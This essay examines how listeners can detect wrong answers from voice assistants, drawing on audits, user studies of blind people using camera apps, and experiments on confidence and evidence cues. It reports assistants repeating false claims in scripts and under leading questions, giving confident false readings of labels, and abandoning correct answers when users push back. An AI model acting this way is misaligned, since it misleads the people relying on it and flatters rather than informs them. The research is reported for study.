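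People may also mean different things by checking. The neuroscientist Almira Osmanović Thunström invented a disease called Bixonomania and described it in a deliberately absurd paper whose first paragraph said the disease did not exist. AI systems began to mention the disease as real, and researchers later cited her paper in a medical article. She told SEE Check that the researchers had probably confirmed that the reference looked legitimate without reading it. If she is right, they could honestly have said in a survey that they checked their sources.

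## How can people catch a wrong spoken answer?

Someone who reads an answer can return to it later and open its sources. A cook who instead hears that her green potatoes are fine once peeled has no sources to open, and she may have eaten the potatoes before she doubts the answer. How much this matters depends on how often spoken answers are wrong and how hard it would be for her to check.

### How often are spoken answers wrong?

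NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sources, audited ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+ for *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026). It tested each assistant on 20 false claims, five each on health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. It put each claim to the assistants in three ways: a neutral question about whether the claim was true, a leading question about its details, worded as if it were true, and a malicious request for a script presenting it as fact.

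| How often the assistant repeated the false claim | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading question | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Request for a false script | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All prompts | 13 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The figures for neutral and leading questions come from NewsGuard's chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The opening of NewsGuard's article swaps the false-script figures for ChatGPT and Gemini, but only the order shown here adds up to NewsGuard's totals.

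The overall failure rates of 22% and 23% are a poor measure of the cook's risk, because they include requests for false scripts, and anyone who makes such a request already knows the script is false. On the two kinds of question that a sincere user might ask, ChatGPT failed 3 times in 40 and Gemini 5 times in 40. Leading questions produced 6 failures and neutral ones 2, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

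The assistants repeated false health claims less often than other false claims. Gemini did so for 1 of 15 prompts and ChatGPT for none. But every claim in the audit had already been debunked, so an assistant that searched the web had a good chance of finding the correction. The audit also contained no true claims, and NewsGuard did not count a refusal to answer as a failure, so an assistant that refused every question would have scored as well as Alexa+.

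Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021) describes an older audit of ordinary health questions, in which researchers asked four assistants about screening for 11 types of cancer. Spoken answers from Google Assistant were about 64% accurate, and those from Microsoft's Cortana were 45% accurate. Alexa usually said it didn't know, and Siri tended to show web pages without speaking an answer. The top web pages that Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana found gave the right screening age only 60% to 70% of the time, so much of the problem lay in the sources.

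In *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants’ Responses to Health-Related Questions*, Bérubé, Kovacs and colleagues asked three voice assistants 60 questions about chronic diseases in early 2021. Google Assistant gave a spoken answer 95% of the time, Alexa 76% and Siri 21%. Siri named no source for 40% of its answers and Alexa for 8.8%, while Google Assistant always named one. The researchers classified the sources but did not check whether the answers were right.

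*Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant* (Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites a 2019 survey in which 74% of smart-speaker owners said they relied on voice assistants to answer general questions. No comparable audit of everyday questions seems to exist for the much more capable voice systems of 2026, so the error rate for a question like the cook's is unknown.

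### Why is it harder to check by ear?

An answer can contain signs that it is wrong. Utz gives an example from the experiments on hearing and reading: an answer about appendicitis listed the most common symptoms, then said that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms. People noticed contradictions like this less often when they heard them than when they read them.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) cites research on other disadvantages of listening, besides the inability to reread. People tend to remember less of what they hear than of what they read, and some people gain less from a second hearing than from rereading. One classroom study found that the best length for listening material was 30 seconds to two minutes, after which concentration fell. Someone who is cooking while they listen may lose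 track sooner than a student in a classroom.

Checking elsewhere also takes more effort. The cook has to dry her hands, find her phone and type the question again. On a screen she could have tapped a link, although most people don't. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users looked at references more than users of the other systems did, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Users were still satisfied with the answers, even when a system's references were less accurate.

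Speech therefore removes a chance to check that many readers would not have used. The people who do check lose the most, and they seem to be a fairly distinct group. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that the strongest influence on whether people checked a chatbot's answer was their general tendency to check. People who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to consult other sources. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people check more often, but it did make them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Teaching people how chatbots fail may therefore help them judge what they find, but may not make them check more often.

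### When the user cannot look

A sighted cook can check the answer by looking at the potato, but a blind cook may be asking because she can't see whether it is green. She can point a camera at it and ask, but then she depends on the assistant for both the answer and the visual evidence to check it against.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people use a camera app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. (Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela is not the González of the listening research.) The app described each photo, and people could ask follow-up questions. They made 551 diary entries, many from their kitchens, and the researchers compared the app's replies with the photos.

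Of the descriptions, 91.8% had no errors, but the answers to follow-up questions were much less accurate. People asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, and the app's replies to 122 of them (22.2%) contained a false statement. That total includes refusals and technical failures. Among the 468 questions that the app answered, the rate was 26%.

Requests to read text were the most common and produced most errors. The app gave 64 answers that were fully or partly correct and 54 (46%) that contained false information. The mistakes were often small but important, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. When text was unreadable, the app tended to give a confident answer anyway.

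Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings usually came when someone found out at once that the answer was wrong. One person asked whether some cheese had blue mould, and the app said it had none, but a friend nearby could see it. Without the friend, the person might have given that answer a good rating. Another participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the app had been right so often.

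The users were experienced and knew that researchers were recording them, so beginners might notice fewer errors. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably read labels better. But better accuracy doesn't make the remaining errors easier to detect without sight.

Blind people have devised their own checks. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) lists retaking the photo from another angle, running it through a second app, using touch or smell, and asking a sighted person when the stakes are high. Context also helps, since someone who hears that there is an accordion in her kitchen can guess that the app is wrong.

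These checks miss many errors. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision people used an object recogniser on cans, bags of crisps and similar items. They caught only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, perhaps because the items felt alike. Checks also take time. Blind computer users interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) said they carried out each step of an AI's instructions, listened to the screen reader's response, then went back to check that nothing had broken. A task that takes a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. One man repeated a useless set of steps two or three times because he thought the mistake was his.

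Chen and colleagues built a tool that automates the cross-checking. It asks three models to describe the same image three times each, then reports where the nine descriptions agree and differ, for example that a chair is "red, pink, or magenta". In a test, 15 blind and low-vision people were 4.9 times as good at identifying unreliable claims with the tool as with a single description. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing the variations. Participants also judged the descriptions less reliable overall, which is appropriate for the claims that varied but could lead people to doubt correct ones too.

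Disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one description is wrong or that the question has no clear answer. Agreement is only as good as the models' independence. Suppose two assistants each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. When they agree, the probability that they are right is:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

The two assistants would disagree on 32% of questions, and the user would then have to find out more or do without an answer. If both assistants made exactly the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and their shared answer would be right only 80% of the time.

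Exploring an image by touch can also make people more sceptical. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes an earlier system that let blind people do this layer by layer, and reports that they became more suspicious of AI errors than people who only read captions. This suggests that people question an answer more when they can examine its parts, although the same method is unlikely to help with a smart speaker.

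### Saying how sure it is, and why

González and colleagues, most of whom were then at Facebook AI, ran the best test of what an assistant could add to its spoken answers. They used questions that people had typed into Google and a system that looked for the answers in Wikipedia. They chose the questions so that the system was right on half. Participants accepted or rejected each answer, gaining 15 cents for accepting a right one and losing 15 for accepting a wrong one. Each group had 75 people, and each person judged 40 answers.

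| What came with the answer | Correct judgments when heard | Correct judgments when read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| How confident the system was | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence, source and a dense one-sentence summary | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Confidence, source and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence, source and a whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

People who heard only the answer judged whether it was correct only slightly better than chance. Stating the system's confidence ("I am 37 percent confident that the answer is...") raised correct judgments by 11 points, and adding the source and a sentence from it raised them by about 7 more. Giving the whole passage helped people who read it, but most of that advantage disappeared when it was spoken, and nearly 65% of listeners thought the responses were too long. A dense summary took no longer than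 the single sentence, about 15 seconds, but did not help significantly more than stating confidence alone.

Every group that heard evidence also heard the name of the Wikipedia article, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of naming the source. Naming it probably helps less than one would hope, because Gaiser and Utz found that listeners rate unsourced answers about as highly as answers from reputable sources. Naming a weak source should help more, since their listeners rated those answers lower.

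A real source can also fail to support the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that an assistant can cite an official report without showing the evidence behind its claims. In the experiment by González and colleagues, people sometimes accepted a wrong answer even though they had just heard the right one. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and quoted a sentence saying that the two leagues together have 30 teams, "with 15 teams in each league". Mix-ups like this made up roughly a third of the errors. In most of the rest, the evidence sounded relevant but did not answer the question. For example, one question asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is, and the evidence was a sentence describing Saint Anthony as a Catholic priest.

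The remedies also lead people to reject some correct answers. Listeners who were told only the confidence accepted 40% of wrong answers, and those who also heard a sentence of evidence accepted 34%. Half of the answers were right, so the overall scores imply that the first group rejected about 24% of right answers and the second about 15%. Adding the evidence therefore reduced both the acceptance of wrong answers and the rejection of right ones.

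Even so, rejecting 15% of right answers is expensive if nearly all answers are right. Suppose an assistant is right with probability *p*, and listeners treat its answers as the evidence-sentence group did. They judge as many answers correctly as someone who simply accepts everything when:

0.85*p* + 0.66(1 − *p*) = *p*

This gives *p* ≈ 0.81. With a more accurate assistant, these habits would produce more mistakes than blind acceptance. People would presumably become less suspicious of an assistant that was usually right and told them so, and wrongly accepting an answer about poison is far worse than wrongly rejecting one. But to be much use with a good assistant, a remedy has to make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, rather than make them doubt all answers more.

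An assistant's stated confidence can help people catch a wrong answer only if it matches the assistant's accuracy. González and colleagues adjusted their system's probabilities to improve the match. Chen and colleagues note that many commercial models don't give outsiders access to such probabilities, and that a single confidence figure for a whole paragraph can't show which of its details are doubtful. Makers could produce confidence figures for their own assistants.

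In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), several participants said that a confidence indicator would help them decide whether to check an answer. They could tolerate low confidence in an answer that turned out to be right, but high confidence in a wrong one would put them off the system. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high". But they were reacting to designs on a screen, and people's opinions of a feature are a poor guide to whether it works. In the experiment by González and colleagues, for example, half of those who heard bare answers called them helpful.

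About half of that group's useful suggestions were to make the voice change with the system's certainty. This would take no extra time and resembles the hesitation people listen for in each other, but the researchers did not test it.

### Checking only when asked

One 15-second answer is tolerable, but 100 of them take 25 minutes to hear, and most of that time is spent on answers that were correct. An assistant could instead reply briefly and give its evidence when the user asks "How do you know?"

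According to IWM's account of her dissertation, Franziska Gaiser sees promise in such verification functions but warns that they work only if people use them. Given the figures on clicking, few people probably would. If only 12% of users asked for the evidence and caught every error in the answers they checked, 88% of the errors would still get through. People may be even less inclined to ask when they like the answer.

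The assistant could also offer evidence without being asked, but only when it is unsure. In several of González and colleagues' groups, between 10% and 35% of the useful comments were requests for something like this. If the assistant was unsure about one answer in five, the extra listening over 100 questions would fall from 25 minutes to five. But its confident errors would come without warning, and the cook is least likely to catch those herself.

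### When the assistant admits a mistake

An assistant could sometimes correct itself later. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people make small talk by text with a chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the error.

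Belief in the false statement fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three methods. But people trusted Drew more when it gave the correction. They rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.59 out of 7 in that case, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry gave the correction and 4.76 when the web page did.

Sen and Lee's experiment supports the claim that people find a chatbot more credible when it corrects its own error than when another source corrects it. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion, that self-correction avoids damage to credibility, because no participants rated the chatbot before the error or talked to a version that made none. Every participant also received a correction, so some of the fall in belief could have come from answering the same question twice.

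The extra trust may not be deserved. The researchers had scripted Drew's correction of its own mistake, but several participants wrongly took it as a sign that Drew learns and checks its claims. A real assistant can correct only the errors it detects, and a user who trusts it more after one correction may be less alert to the errors it misses.

Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't solve this. In the SYAUDIO tests, models abandoned many right answers when a simulated user pushed back, especially in speech. If the cook's speaker changes its answer about her potatoes after she objects, the new answer may correct a mistake or just agree with her. Self-correction still has a practical advantage for voice, because a correction on a web page won't reach someone who heard the original answer in her kitchen. Her speaker could tell her the next time she uses it, although that may be too late to help with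 that meal.

### Better sources

Amazon attributes Alexa+'s perfect score to its use of licensed news. One of the company's vice-presidents told NewsGuard that it has partnerships with outlets including the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times and more than 200 local newspapers. She also mentioned guardrails and continual testing. NewsGuard presents the audit as evidence that access to accurate news can prevent an assistant from spreading false claims, but it sells reliability ratings and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

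That may be right, but the audit compared three products that differ in many ways, and Blachez and colleagues acknowledge that the companies don't disclose enough to explain the differences. A proper test would compare the same assistant with and without the licensed sources, and include true claims to see whether the assistant became too reluctant to confirm them.

Earlier partnerships had mixed results. Amazon began working with Britain's National Health Service in 2019, and Bérubé and colleagues suggest that this may be why Alexa did better in their audit than in one from 2018. But in 2021 Alexa cited expert sources for only 60% of its spoken health answers, compared with 74% for Google Assistant. Google had worked with the Mayo Clinic since 2015, according to Stanford HAI, but more than a third of its spoken answers about cancer screening were wrong. Licensed news would also be of little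 help to the cook, because newspapers seldom report on solanine.

The main advantage of this remedy is that users don't have to do anything extra, such as remembering to check an answer or sitting through a longer one. But they still can't tell which answers come from a licensed source unless the assistant says so.

### Asking from both sides

Without waiting for any company to act, the cook can ask her questions in a way that doesn't reveal which answer she hopes for. The NewsGuard results tend to favour neutral questions but are too few to prove much. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared users who asked as believers in a claim with users who asked as fact-checkers. The framing had a small but statistically significant effect on how credible the assistants' sources were, and the choice of assistant had a larger effect.

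Neutral wording takes no extra effort when the user remembers to use it, but she may not notice that her question favors one answer. Neutral wording also helps less with an assistant that remembers her opinions.

People can also ask the assistant for the opposing case. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) proposes voice systems that read out arguments on both sides of a disputed question. It is a plan for experiments, so it offers no evidence yet that listeners would end up with more accurate beliefs. Leung and Urminsky's balanced chatbot answers did change people's minds, but those answers were in text. Models can also argue persuasively for false conspiracy theories, so a user who always asks for the other side will sometimes hear a persuasive case against something true.

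A cheaper test is to ask the question twice, leaning in opposite directions. Suppose the cook has the swayed speaker from the earlier example. When she sounds hopeful, it says "safe" with probability 0.95 if the potatoes are safe and 0.8 if they are not. Suppose also that it leans just as far the other way when she sounds worried, so that it then says "safe" with probability 0.2 if they are safe and 0.05 if they are not. If she starts at even odds and it says "safe" both times, her odds become:

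(0.95/0.8) × (0.2/0.05) = 4.75

That is a credence of about 83%, compared with the 54% that a single hopeful question would justify. But if it agrees with her both times, saying "safe" to the hopeful question and "not safe" to the worried one, her odds are:

(0.95/0.8) × (0.8/0.95) = 1

The two answers cancel out, and she is back at 50%. With this speaker, that would happen about three times in four, whether or not the potatoes were safe. She still wouldn't know if she could eat them, but she would know that the answers hadn't helped, which she couldn't have known from a single yes.

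The calculation treats the two answers as independent, so she should ask the second question in a new conversation so that the first reply doesn't influence the second. The method also detects only a tendency to agree with her, so an assistant that wrongly treats peeling as always enough would say "safe" both times and pass. The method takes about 20 seconds and works with wet hands, but none of the experiments here tested whether people would use it or act on its results.
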